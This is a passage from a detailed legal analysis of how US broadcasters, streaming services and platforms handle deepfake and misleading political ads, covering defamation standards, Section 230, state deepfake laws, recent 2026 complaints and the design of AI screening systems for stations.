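*Sullivan* concerned a full-page ad that a civil rights committee had bought in the New York Times. The ad contained errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama, and the Times could have caught some of them by checking its own news files. The paper also did not print the retraction that a city commissioner demanded. The Court held that neither the failure to check nor the failure to retract proved actual malice, partly because the staff who accepted the ad had relied on the good reputation of people it listed as supporters.

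That protects a station that airs a super PAC's deepfake without suspecting anything, but it protects the station less once a letter challenging the ad arrives. The Times had printed its ad once, before the demand came, but a station may run a political spot several times a day for weeks, and every airing after the letter is a new decision to broadcast a challenged ad. Earlier airings should still be judged by what the station knew then.

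KAB's *Defamation by Tweet*, a bulletin from a state broadcasters' association, describes a lawsuit by Congressman Devin Nunes. A magazine had suggested that his family's farm used illegal migrant labor. Nunes sued, denying that he knew about any such workers, and the reporter later tweeted a link to the article. A federal appeals court found no malice in the original article, because the publisher had no reason to doubt it when it appeared. But the court held that a jury could find the tweet defamatory, because the reporter posted it after Nunes's denial.

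The bulletin's advice to take such letters seriously is sound, but the Nunes ruling is weaker authority than it seems. The ruling only allowed the case to proceed, and the reporter and the magazine later won in the trial court. KAB also says malice includes "having reason to believe" that a statement is false, which is easier to prove than the serious doubts *St. Amant* requires. The Supreme Court has endorsed the view that a publisher need not accept a denial, however forceful, because people usually deny accusations.

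#### What the station's own checking changes

Declining to investigate a complaint in order to avoid learning that an ad is false may not protect a station. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against an Ohio newspaper that had printed an accusation against a candidate for judge. The candidate had given the paper a tape recording that bore on the charge, but nobody there listened to it. The Court said that failing to investigate does not prove malice by itself, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can.

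A station that never opens the original footage it was sent would be in much the same position. If the station watches the footage, sees that the ad is a forgery and keeps running it, the candidate has very good evidence of malice. If it compares the footage with the ad and reasonably decides that the ad is fair, the comparison is its best defense, especially if someone wrote down the reasons at the time.

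The evidence a candidate can offer depends on the type of fake. If the sponsor edited a real interview, the candidate can send the original, and the station can compare the two in a few minutes. If the speech never took place, there is no original, so the candidate can send only a denial, perhaps in a sworn statement, and any genuine footage of the event where the speech supposedly happened. The station should then ask the sponsor when and where the candidate spoke. If a super PAC can't answer, the station has a serious reason to doubt the clip.

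Footage that a station knows is fake is not necessarily defamatory. Broadcast Law Blog described the NRSC's March video of Talarico's old posts, in which the AI-generated Talarico also interjected remarks such as "so true". A station that aired it would have known from the label that the footage was fake. But the posts were real, and to prove defamation he would have had to show that the invented remarks made him look materially worse than the posts did. A super PAC's version of "King James", with its altered wording, would be considerably riskier to air.

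#### Deciding whether to pull the ad

The station may take down a third-party ad while it reviews the complaint, but not a candidate ad. It can ask the complaining campaign exactly what is false, ask the sponsor for its sources, and offer to run a corrected version. It also needs to check whether state law requires a label. The complaint has to reach someone with the authority to act on it, and that person should reply to both the campaign and the sponsor.

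Many stations will find it cheaper to drop the ad. Suppose a super PAC's order is worth $40,000 to a station, and winning a defamation suit would cost the station $300,000 in legal fees. If the chance of being sued is more than about 13%, the station loses money on average by keeping the ad, even if it is certain to win. Insurance changes this calculation, as do state laws that let defendants recover fees from people who bring weak suits over political speech. But a candidate with a poor case can still get an accurate ad removed by convincingly threatening to sue, and the sponsor has no federal right to make the station air it again.

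### Letters about edited and outdated clips

The disputes that have reached television stations mostly involve older techniques. Broadcast Law Blog describes two lawsuits filed after stations kept running ads they had been told misrepresented a candidate's words.

Donald Trump's campaign filed the first such lawsuit in April 2020, against a small television station in Rhinelander, Wisconsin, rather than the super PAC that made the ad. The super PAC, the Democratic group Priorities USA, had spliced one of his speeches so that he seemed to call COVID a hoax. The campaign said he was calling Democrats' criticism of his response a hoax. The station argued that the edit had not materially changed the meaning of his remarks about the virus, and the case ended in dismissal.

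Evan McMullin, an independent candidate for the US Senate in Utah in 2022, had a better argument. The ads against him edited a CNN interview so that he seemed to call all Republicans racist, when he had said that only some elements of the party were. Anyone could compare the ad with the broadcast, and the difference between "some" and "all" seems material. He sued stations that had not pulled the ads. No court appears to have held them liable, and he lost the election to Mike Lee. As the blog notes, a station has to pay to defend such a case even if it wins.

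Representative Kevin Kiley's campaign demanded that KXTV, the ABC station in Sacramento, remove an ad containing an unaltered but outdated news clip (Keys, *Kevin Kiley campaign demands TV station remove political ad*, September 24, 2026). Kiley had left the Republican Party in March and was seeking re-election as an independent. The ad, which compared him to a duck, came from 314 Action Fund, a political action committee backing his Democratic opponent, Richard Pan. It included old footage of a news anchor saying that Trump had endorsed Kiley "in this race", but the anchor was referring to the 2022 race.

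KXTV could easily check the letter's claim. Kiley's campaign could probably have shown that the clip was misleading and, if KXTV kept airing it, that the station knew. Defamation would have been harder to show, because a presidential endorsement does not ordinarily damage a politician's reputation, even if it loses him votes. The campaign demanded only that KXTV stop airing the ad in its current form, so a caption giving the year might have been enough. KXTV's owner had not responded to the reporter by publication, and what the station did next does not seem to be public.

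The same day, Representative Victoria Spartz's campaign said her lawyers had demanded that Indianapolis television stations stop airing an ad by Commonsense Hoosiers PAC. She said the ad falsely portrayed her as profiting from stock trading while in Congress (Larry, 2026, *Spartz demands TV stations stop airing PAC ad about stock transactions*). A station would judge that claim from financial records, regardless of whether the footage was genuine.

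### The 2026 complaints about AI videos

The best-known complaints about deepfakes that year went to government officials or the sponsor. None of the videos is known to have run on broadcast television.

#### Cathy Kipp in Colorado

The Independence Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed Proposition NN, a November ballot measure to let Colorado keep more tax revenue. In June it posted a 45-second video on social media with an AI-generated version of Cathy Kipp, the Democratic state senator who sponsored the bill behind the measure. The fake Kipp is a grocery clerk who won't give a customer change because management has decided to keep it for education. *State Senator Tests Colorado's 'Deepfake Disclosure' Law* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a small disclosure was visible for about three seconds: "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?"

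Kipp complained to the secretary of state's office on August 5, exactly 90 days before the election and the first day covered by the state's disclosure law. The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1147* (2024), lists her among its sponsors and also allows candidates to sue. The secretary of state's office planned to investigate, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado Senator Cathy Kipp submits first complaint under state’s deepfake disclosure law*.

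The state's Elections Division took up the complaint in September. CBS News' *Deepfake ad of Colorado state senator prompts first-of-its-kind court case* (2026) covered the dispute around October 10, but the ruling came only after the vote. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported on November 25 that hearing officer Macon Cowles agreed the disclaimer was too small and too brief. But the law exempts satire and parody, without defining either. The division argued that the video was political advocacy and did not parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done. The institute's lawyer replied that no reasonable person would think the scene was real. Cowles sided with the institute and dismissed the complaint, which Kipp cannot refile.

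CBS News Colorado's *Colorado state lawmaker files complaint over a deepfake video with secretary of state's office* reports that the video was a response to remarks Kipp had made on the Senate floor in April, which left the division's argument about parody open to question. If the institute had bought television time, a station that received a letter from Kipp would have had to decide within a day or two whether the video was satire. A hearing officer settled that question months after Kipp first raised it.

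Proposition NN passed anyway. Two other deepfake complaints were still awaiting review in Colorado.

#### Vikki Goodwin in Texas

Goodwin filed her criminal complaint against Dan Patrick, her opponent for lieutenant governor, with the Travis County sheriff on Saturday, September 19. Patrick had posted two AI-generated videos of her on X. In a sworn statement, Goodwin said the "person" in the video looked like her but was not, and that she had not done or said what it showed.

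The Texas ban covers only the 30 days before an election, and Goodwin filed 45 days before November 3. She counted from the start of early voting on October 19, which would put her filing on the first day of the window. Patrick's spokesman, Allen Blakemore, called the videos obvious parody and denied that the campaign had published any of them within 30 days of the election. The ordinary meaning of "election" probably favors Patrick.

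Leggio (2026) reported in *Vikki Goodwin files police complaint on Dan Patrick ads* that Patrick's campaign took the videos down the next day. Goodwin's communications director said this looked like an admission of guilt. It may equally have been an easy way to end a bad news story. No prosecution appears to have followed by early December.

#### Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin

In August, Representative Derrick Van Orden posted an AI video on X in which Cooke, the Democrat running against him, seems to say she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible" and give illegal immigrants free healthcare. Her lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter on September 30, complaining of a pattern of such videos. According to Walker, Van Orden answered with an AI-generated duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt, yelling "cease and desist." There seems to be no report of a retraction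 or a lawsuit since.

In North Carolina, Democrat Jessica Bichler sent a similar letter in August to her Republican opponent, state senator Michael Lee, over AI-generated ads. North Carolina has no law against AI in campaign ads, so she had fewer legal grounds to threaten him.

### How long the remedies took

| Complaint | Where the ad ran | AI-generated | Days left before November 3 | Result before the vote |
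|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kipp, to the Colorado secretary of state | Social media | Yes | 90 | No ruling |
| Goodwin, to the Travis County sheriff | X | Yes | 45 | Patrick's campaign deleted the videos within a day |
| Kiley, to KXTV | Broadcast television | Not the disputed clip | 40 | No public answer |
| Spartz, to Indianapolis stations | Broadcast television | No sign of it | 40 | No public answer |
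| Cooke, to Van Orden | X | Yes | 34 | He replied with a mocking video |

Goodwin's complaint is the only one known to have been followed by the removal of an ad in time to matter. She got that result without a ruling, a month before early voting began. Some people had already seen the videos, and deleting a post does not remove copies.

The formal procedures were much slower. Kipp filed at the first opportunity and got a decision about sixteen weeks later. In Montana, the commissioner of political practices, Christopher Gallus, received complaints about altered photos in campaign flyers. State rules gave his office five days to decide whether a complaint met the initial requirements. But Gallus (2026), in *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus*, said that he extended the response deadline to May 18 and then extended it again, citing the newness of the law and the pending litigation.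 The response came on August 10, after the June primary, and he soon agreed to drop the complaints on the ground that the flyers were satire.

Kipp's complaint was the first under Colorado's law, and later cases may go faster now that officials have worked through one. But a regulator who hurried would be more likely to punish satire or a genuine clip by mistake. A court can also restrict the law a complainant relies on in the middle of a campaign. *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads* (Ambarian, 2026) reported that a federal judge limited enforcement of Montana's statute in September, and that voters there could expect more AI in campaign ads in the weeks that followed.

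Lawsuits take even longer. Trump's campaign sued nearly seven months before the 2020 election and never got a ruling that the ad was false. McMullin sued in October 2022, about a month before the election. Connaughton, the Ohio candidate, lost his election in November 1983, and the Supreme Court upheld his award in June 1989. A quick court order against an ad is also unlikely, because American courts very rarely stop speech before a trial finds it unlawful.

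Some of these letters and complaints probably had more effect as publicity than as legal action. Goodwin's campaign gave her sworn statement to a newspaper, and Spartz's campaign announced its own demand. Voters can learn from news reports within a day that a video is fake, and no court can act that fast. But the coverage also shows the fake to more people, and Van Orden's duck suggests that some candidates will enjoy the attention.

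The quickest remedy is a letter to a station about a third-party ad, because a manager can pull the ad within hours without anyone's permission. This matters most in the last weekend before the election, when officials have no time to act and a rival has little time to prepare a reply. A station that sells time to super PACs should have someone on call through election day who can review such a letter and the evidence and pull the ad.

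## Ads on platforms and streaming services

A complaint about a candidate's deepfake can be more effective with YouTube or a streaming service than with a television station. The no-censorship rule applies only to covered carriers, so streaming services, cable networks and social platforms may refuse a candidate's ad, ask for changes, or take it down partway through its run.

Platforms and streaming services decide for themselves which candidate ads to carry. The Trump campaign ad that CNN rejected in October 2019 made unproven claims about Joe Biden and Ukraine. Facebook carried the ad and turned down the Biden campaign's request to remove it. No law required either decision. In July 2022 Hulu, which Disney controlled, refused ads about abortion and guns from Democratic party committees. A broadcast station could also have refused those ads, because parties rather than candidates bought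 them. But Suraj Patel, a Democratic candidate for Congress in New York, complained that Hulu had also rejected his ad, which a station would have had to air. Disney soon agreed to accept ads on such subjects but said Hulu could still ask for edits, which a station can hardly do with a candidate's ad without risking a censorship finding.

### What a service loses

A service that can refuse a candidate's ad does not get broadcaster immunity, and Broadcast Law Blog warns that streaming companies may be liable for what candidates' ads say. If CNN ran "King James" and James Talarico sued, CNN would have to rely on the *Sullivan* standard, as a newspaper would. That standard would protect CNN much less once Talarico had sent it convincing evidence of the forgery.

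Online services have another defense in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating them as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed in a California case discussed below, gives the test used by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. For the defense to apply, the defendant must provide an "interactive computer service", which includes any service that gives many users access to a server. The claim must also treat the defendant as a publisher, and the material must come from someone else.

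Suppose Ken Paxton's campaign had paid to run "King James" on YouTube, and Talarico sued YouTube's owner, Google, for defamation. Google should win because YouTube is an interactive computer service, the claim treats Google as a publisher, and the campaign made the video. CNN's cable feed probably isn't an interactive computer service, since viewers don't use a computer server to watch it, but a streaming app probably is.

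A campaign's payment for an ad does not remove the platform's Section 230 protection. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024), Facebook users who had lost money to scam ads sued Meta, which had sold the advertising space. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred their negligence claim and several others.

A warning letter matters much less to a platform covered by Section 230 than to a station that airs a super PAC's ad. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man told AOL that somebody was posting offensive messages in his name. The Fourth Circuit held that AOL was not liable even though it knew about the messages. So YouTube may be in a better legal position than CNN or the television station, because it can remove Paxton's ad and is probably safe from a defamation suit if it leaves the ad up.

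Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law or intellectual property law, however, and courts disagree about whether a state-law right to control one's own likeness counts as intellectual property. The Third Circuit decided in 2021 that it does, in a case about a dating service's Facebook ad that used a photograph of Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia news anchor, without her permission. The Ninth Circuit recognizes only federal intellectual property claims under the exception. A candidate whose face appears in a deepfake ad would therefore have a better chance against a platform in Philadelphia than in Los Angeles, though many likeness laws exempt political speech.

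The Section 230 defense may also take longer to work than it used to. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a Ninth Circuit panel dismissed Meta's early appeals from rulings denying it Section 230 protection (Nguyen, 2026). According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court treated Section 230 as a defense to liability, not as immunity from being sued. A service that loses a motion to dismiss will usually have to go to trial before it can appeal.

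### Ads that a service helps to make, choose or insert

Section 230 protects a service from liability only for content that other people provide. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing material as one of its providers. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit applied this definition to Roommates.com, which required people looking for housing to answer questions about their sex and sexual orientation and used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had no protection for that part of the service because it had helped develop the allegedly illegal content.

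A streaming company that edits a campaign's footage or records a new voice-over runs the same risk, as does a platform whose advertising software creates part of the ad. In 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss Australian businessman Andrew Forrest's suit over scam Facebook ads that used his likeness, because Meta had not shown at that stage that its advertising tools played no part in creating the ads' content. By then Meta had barred political advertisers from using its generative AI tools, which lowers this risk for campaign ads.

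Anyone can upload a video to YouTube, but a streaming service usually sells political time through a sales team or an agency, reviews the ad, and inserts it into a break in a show. Choosing an ad is different from making one, but it still raises the question of whether Section 230 protects the service. Broadcast Law Blog cautions that Section 230 may protect online candidate ads but that it matters how the ad became part of the program offering.

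In most of the country, a streaming service should not lose its protection just for selecting an ad, because choosing what to run is part of publishing. In *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), a website operator chose an email to post and lightly edited it. The Ninth Circuit thought that choosing the email did not make it his own content, but left open whether its author had meant it for publication. A campaign that sends a finished ad to a streaming service does intend it to be published.

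The Third Circuit has given platforms less protection. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended to the girl. The court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not cover them. A candidate could make the same argument about an ad that a platform's software selected for particular viewers. The Fourth Circuit disagreed the next year, in a suit that blamed Facebook's algorithm for radicalizing the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church. It treated arranging other people's posts as ordinary publishing.

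The *Anderson* court relied on the Supreme Court's view that curating posts is expressive. Platforms use that view to resist state laws, but it may weaken their Section 230 defense. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an August 2026 note from the law firm Crowell, suggests that a platform that adds its own content might expect stronger First Amendment protection in return for weaker Section 230 protection. But it cites a ruling that month on California's limits on addictive feeds for minors as a reason to doubt that courts will accept this tradeoff.

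A service can also become liable by making promises. The *Calise* court let the contract claims continue because the users said Meta had promised in its terms to act against deceptive ads. A platform that publicly commits to labeling AI in political ads and then ignores a complaint could face a similar claim, though a candidate would have to show that the wording was a promise to users, not just a statement of policy.

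### Why a newspaper can refuse

Pat Tornillo, the head of a teachers' union, ran for the Florida legislature in 1972. The *Miami Herald* published two editorials against him. A 1913 Florida law gave a candidate attacked by a newspaper the right to a free reply as prominent as the original, and Tornillo demanded one. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law.

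Five years earlier, in *Red Lion*, the Court had upheld a very similar right of reply on radio and television. Chief Justice Burger's opinion in *Tornillo* does not mention that case. He accepted that the newspaper business had become concentrated and that most cities had only one publisher, but not that this justified the law. He reasoned that printing a reply takes space and money, so an editor might avoid the controversy. Even if a reply took neither, the law would intrude on an editor's choice of what to print.

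The usual explanation for the difference is that broadcast frequencies are scarce and newspapers do not need them. This distinction is more legal than economic, since a town could easily have had one newspaper and four television stations. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Court declined to extend the scarcity reasoning to the internet, which it did not consider comparably scarce.

The government can sometimes require private companies to carry speech. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring cable systems to carry local stations. But Congress adopted those rules to preserve free broadcast television for homes without cable, and they did not depend on what the stations broadcast. A duty to carry candidates' ads is harder to defend on both points, because it favors particular speakers for the sake of what they have to say.

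Supporters of platform duties prefer to compare platforms to a shopping mall. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed California to require a mall to admit students collecting signatures, and nobody would think the mall agreed with their petition. In 2006 the Court let Congress require law schools that take federal money to admit military recruiters. Reid, in *NetChoice’s First Amendment Litigation Adventures Approved for a Second Season*, explains that the majority distinguished both cases in its 2024 social media decision and grouped platforms with newspapers, parade organizers and other speakers who exercise editorial discretion.

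### Florida's attempt to keep candidates on platforms

The case that brought social media to the Court also came from Florida. Governor Ron DeSantis signed SB 7072 in May 2021, four months after the major platforms suspended Donald Trump's accounts. The law prohibited platforms from willfully "deplatforming" a candidate, which it defined as a ban that was permanent or longer than 14 days. According to the Florida Senate's *SB 7072*, the fine is $250,000 a day for banning a statewide candidate and $25,000 a day for any other. A platform that banned a gubernatorial candidate for the last 60 days of a campaign could have owed $15 million.

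*Litigation to Protect Online Speech*, a page by CCIA, one of the two technology trade groups that sued, calls the law a "must-carry" statute for the internet. That label fits accounts and posts but not ads, because nothing in the candidate provisions required platforms to sell advertising. The law also stopped platforms from using algorithms to promote or bury posts by or about candidates, but it exempted paid promotion. A platform could have refused to run a Florida candidate's deepfake as an ad and still complied, as long as it left the candidate's account alone.

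The candidate provision may have had little force even without a First Amendment problem. The statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Social media deplatforming of political candidates*, allows enforcement only as far as Section 230 permits, and platforms argue that Section 230 protects their decisions to remove users as well as to keep them.

A federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. In May 2022 the Eleventh Circuit mostly agreed with him, in a decision that relied heavily on *Tornillo*, as the digital rights group EFF (2022) explained. A different appeals court sided with Texas, which had barred large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint, and the Supreme Court took both cases.

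In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to send the cases back without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not made the comparison that a challenge to an entire statute requires. As The Volokh Conspiracy summarizes it, a judge has to work out everything the law applies to, then decide whether the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the constitutional ones. The Florida law, for example, might cover private messages or payment apps as well as news feeds.

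Five justices went further, to keep the lower courts from repeating what they saw as mistakes. They concluded that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own standards to select and arrange posts in a main feed, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve the ideological balance it prefers. The majority opinion did not address paid political ads, but if a platform has a right to leave a candidate's free posts out of the feed, it probably also has a right to refuse his paid ads.

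The Florida case is ongoing. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on June 18, Judge Robert Hinkle declined to rule for either side without a trial. He rejected Florida's main argument, that the First Amendment does not apply because algorithms pick the posts. He reasoned that humans write the standards and build them into the software, so curation that combines human and algorithmic choices is still protected. But he thought a platform that mainly shows people whatever keeps them watching "might well be subject to significant regulation" that would not survive if applied to other platforms. That distinction is the most promising legal opening for anyone who wants to impose duties on platforms.

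The rule on posts by or about candidates bars a platform from placing them above or below other posts, or making them more or less prominent. Hinkle called compliance "literally impossible" because every post in a feed is above or below something. Florida replied that the rule just meant chronological order, but that is not in the text.

Florida is not enforcing its ban on deplatforming candidates because both sides have kept to the parts of the original injunction that the Eleventh Circuit upheld. The case appears to have had no trial ruling by early December 2026.

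### California's attempt to take deepfakes down

California went in the opposite direction. Its AB 2655, signed in September 2024, covered platforms, search engines and advertising networks with at least a million users in the state. They had to give Californians a way to report deceptive election content and had to answer each report within 36 hours. In the 120 days before an election, they had to remove a realistic fake of a candidate within 72 hours of a report if it was likely to damage the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects and they knew this or recklessly disregarded it. Outside that period, and for some content in ads, a label was enough.

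This law would not have covered "King James" because Talarico was not running for an office to which it applied. It probably would have covered a version aimed at a candidate for governor of California, unless the ad counted as parody, which the law exempted but did not define.

The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) held that Section 230 preempted the whole statute and barred California from enforcing it against X and the video site Rumble. Judge John Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment, though he struck down AB 2839 on that ground the same month. The state then agreed with the other plaintiffs not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 protects, so the law has no effect on platforms unless an appeals court revives it.

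Mendez gave his reasons from the bench, and X Corp. quotes them at length. He reasoned that removing other people's content is what publishers do, so punishing a platform for failing to remove it treats the platform as a publisher. He thought a label was similar to an edit because it changes how a post appears. He struck down the reporting system along with the removal and labeling duties it served, and also found that it conflicted with a separate part of Section 230, which protects services that give users tools to restrict objectionable material.

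California's best argument on appeal is that the law leaves platforms no editorial choice. A platform must remove a reported video that meets the definition, whatever it thinks of the video. X Corp. replied that the state would then be making a publisher's decision for it. X Corp. seems right about removal, since the Ninth Circuit has repeatedly described removing posts as publishing. The ruling on labels is easier to question, because a notice beside a video adds the platform's own words without changing the video, and it is hard to call that editing.

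The practical objections were strong too. X carries about 170 billion posts a year, and in the first half of 2024 its users filed 224 million reports of all kinds. The judge counted at least 866 candidates in California's 2026 elections. A legislative analysis had warned that a platform would need to know who was a candidate, when the election was, and whether the person had really said the words. The law also let candidates sue over a fake that stayed up but let nobody sue over the removal of a genuine video, so a cautious platform would have removed too much.

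In January 2026 California asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate the law, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. The court does not appear to have ruled. If the lower court's ruling stands, Section 230 will override a state's takedown rules for platforms much as Section 315 overrides a state's penalties for stations. Unlike stations, however, platforms may refuse a candidate's ad.

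### The rules platforms chose

Several companies have chosen to require disclosures similar to those the FCC proposed in 2024. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (June 2026) lists Facebook, Instagram and YouTube among the platforms with their own disclosure rules for political ads.

| Company | Paid political ads in the US | AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Google, including YouTube | Accepts them from verified advertisers | Rule since November 2023: advertisers must disclose realistic synthetic depictions of people or events |
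| Meta | Accepts them from authorized advertisers | Rule since January 2024: advertisers must disclose realistic AI-made or altered images, video or audio |
| X | Lifted its 2019 ban in 2023 | No known disclosure form for political ads; a general policy against deceptive synthetic media |
| TikTok | Banned them in 2019 | No ad rule needed under the ban; users must label realistic AI content in ordinary posts |

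Google's and Meta's rules are narrower than the FCC's proposal. Both exempt minor edits such as cropping or color correction, so a candidate whose software smoothed a crease in his suit would not have to disclose it. Both also rely on advertisers to declare AI content honestly when they place an ad. But unlike the FCC, a platform can reject an ad from a campaign that lied and penalize its account.

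In 2026, MediaPost found Christopher Kohls's fake Kamala Harris ad still on YouTube, labeled as parody and carrying a notice about "altered or synthetic content". The notice was voluntary. Under the court's reading of Section 230, California could not have used AB 2655 to make YouTube add it.

Companies can drop these rules as easily as they adopted them. Facebook, for example, began paying outside fact-checkers in 2016. It reduced the reach of posts they rated false and refused to run those posts as ads. In September 2019 it confirmed that it would not send politicians' own statements and ads to the fact-checkers. When Senator Elizabeth Warren protested by buying an ad that falsely claimed Mark Zuckerberg had endorsed Trump, the company defended its policy by pointing to the FCC's rule against censoring candidates, though no law required Facebook to adopt a version of that rule.

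#### Adriel Hampton's campaign

Adriel Hampton, a San Francisco political marketer, tested the exemption a few weeks later. His political action committee, the Really Online Lefty League, had run a Facebook ad that spliced clips to make Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, appear to support the Green New Deal. Fact-checkers rated the ad false, and Facebook took it down because the exemption covered politicians but not political action committees. On October 28, 2019, Hampton registered as a candidate for governor of California in the 2022 election, saying openly that he did so to be able to run false ads.

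The next day, Facebook refused to give him the exemption. It reasoned that he had registered to get around its policy, so fact-checkers could still review his ads.

A broadcaster could not have rejected Hampton because of his reason for running, since the FCC's test for a legally qualified candidate does not consider motive. He would still have failed the test in October 2019, because he could not yet qualify for a ballot that was more than two years away. If he had waited and qualified, any California station that sold time in the governor's race would have had to run his spliced Graham ad, provided he appeared in it.

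Facebook's rule was easier to abuse as written, because filing a form seemed to be enough to qualify. But the company could also stop abuse more easily, since it could change its interpretation overnight. A candidate with an unpopular message might reasonably fear that flexibility.

Meta's exemption of politicians from fact-checking now has little effect in the United States, because the company no longer runs a fact-checking program there. In January 2025 it announced that it would end the program and rely on notes written by users, and it said that paid ads would not get notes at first. Meta kept its disclosure rule for AI in political ads.

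### What a no-censorship rule for platforms would require

If Congress applied Section 315(a)'s ban on censorship to paid ads on platforms, a platform that sold space to one candidate in a race could not reject a rival's deepfake. It would have to run "King James" uncut, even after Talarico sent proof that the sermon never took place. It could ask the Paxton campaign to disclose its use of AI but could not reject the ad because of the answer. It would be uncertain whether YouTube could still add its own notice, as it is for a television station.

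The platform would have to know which advertisers were real candidates. Florida's law required platforms to give users a way to identify themselves as candidates, and the platform could then confirm their candidacy on an election office's website, according to the Florida Senate. A national platform would have to check candidates in far more races than a station in Corpus Christi, which deals with a few dozen, because it would cover every school board in the country.

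It would also need a rule for delivery. A television ad runs at the hour the candidate bought. On a platform, software usually holds an auction for each viewer and factors in how likely that person is to respond, so two candidates who spend the same amount can reach very different audiences. Under the *Becker* ruling, a station may not move an ad to a worse hour because of its content. Software that shows an ad to fewer people because viewers dislike it is, in some sense, limiting the ad because of its content, and a literal ban on that would have the same problem Judge Hinkle found in Florida's law.

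Extending the no-censorship rule to platforms would not require them to accept political ads, so TikTok could keep its ban unless Congress also added a reasonable access rule. Super PACs would gain no rights, and platforms could still remove the NRSC's deepfake of Talarico and deepfakes from private users or foreign governments. Platforms also would not have to recommend a candidate's videos to people who had not asked for them.

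A similar law for platforms would need to handle free posts carefully, because Section 315(a) also covers unpaid appearances. If Congress copied the wording without limiting it to ads, every post in which a candidate appeared on his own account might become a protected use. The platform then could not remove his threats or harassment unless an exception allowed it.

A platform required to carry candidate ads could claim the protection from liability that stations received in *WDAY*. Section 230 already provides most of that protection, but not against a likeness claim in the Third Circuit. A court could infer the rest, as Justice Black did for stations, or Congress could write it into the statute and spare platforms the years of uncertainty that WDAY and other stations faced.

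## Designing AI screening that respects the law

Political ads arrive faster than a station's sales office can study them, so software that estimates whether a video is AI-generated could help. A station may run it on every ad, but who bought the time and where the ad will run determine what the station may do with the result. The review process therefore has to establish both before the result can affect the ad.

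### Checking the order before the video

A screening system can block a suspicious ad, label it, escalate it to a person, or only record the result. To determine which of these responses the law allows, the system needs the name of the committee paying for the ad, the office at stake, whether the sponsoring candidate appears, and the carrier and time slot.

| Ad | Block | Label | Escalate | Record |
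|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate ad on a covered carrier | No | General notice on every ad in the race; a specific label only on legal advice | Yes, but the ad keeps running | Yes |
| Coordinated party or joint fundraising ad on a covered carrier | Not automatically, because the law is unsettled | Ask the buyer to add one | Yes, to a lawyer | Yes |
| Super PAC ad on a covered carrier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
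| Any ad on a streaming service or platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A screening system built with good intentions is most likely to break the law when it sends an ad to a human reviewer, because review software usually holds an item until somebody clears it. If the system flags a candidate's ad on Friday evening and the reviewer comes back on Monday, the ad misses the weekend because of its content. If nobody responds in time, the system should therefore air a candidate ad but hold a super PAC ad.

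While a flagged candidate ad runs, the reviewer can still draft a reply to the complaint that will probably come, and check the ad for rare content, such as a false voting date or emergency alert tones, that might justify going to a lawyer or a court.

A station's screening records for third-party ads are evidence if a candidate sues. Suppose the software rates a super PAC's ad as almost certainly fake and the station airs it without anyone reviewing the result. The candidate will use the log to argue that the station had serious doubts about the ad or deliberately avoided the truth. A score from unreliable software doesn't prove that anyone at the station doubted the ad, but a station that never reads its own flags would have a harder time defending itself. A station should screen third-party ads only if it has someone to review the results. Broadcaster immunity covers candidate ads, so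 logging their scores doesn't carry this risk.

Asking ad buyers whether they used AI is cheaper than any screening software. Skall (2026) recommends in *Special Report*, a column for broadcasters, that stations adopt a policy on AI and obtain certifications from advertisers about their use of it. A station can refuse an ad from a super PAC that won't sign, but it must air a candidate's ad even without a certification.

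### When one system feeds a station and a streaming service

If a super PAC sends a streaming service a fake confession by a Senate nominee, the service can let its software reject the ad automatically, because the super PAC has no federal right to the ad time. If the software rejects a legitimate ad, the service loses a sale and annoys a customer.

If Ken Paxton's campaign orders time for the ad "King James" on a Corpus Christi station and the station's AI screening software rejects it, the station has censored a federal candidate. Repeated rejections could put its license at risk under the reasonable access rule. The software would be right that James Talarico never gave the speech in the ad, but that would not protect the station.

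A station group that sells broadcast and streaming time in one package may store the video once and use it for every order. This causes trouble if the system attaches its decision to the video. If the streaming side rejects "King James", the file's status changes to "blocked" and the ad drops out of the broadcast schedule, although nobody at the station decided to refuse it. An employee who notices might mark the file "must air", but then the streaming copy runs too, without broadcaster immunity.

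Software that compares new uploads with previously blocked ones can make the same mistake. Suppose a super PAC copies the video from Paxton's website and the station rejects its order on Monday. If the campaign submits the identical video on Tuesday, the system matches it to the blocked copy and rejects it.

The remedy is to attach each screening decision to an order line (one buyer, one carrier and one time slot), so that the same file can be blocked on the streaming service and still run on the station. A station group could test this before the election season by sending a dummy candidate ad with AI footage through the system and checking that it reaches the broadcast schedule.

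### How often a flag is right

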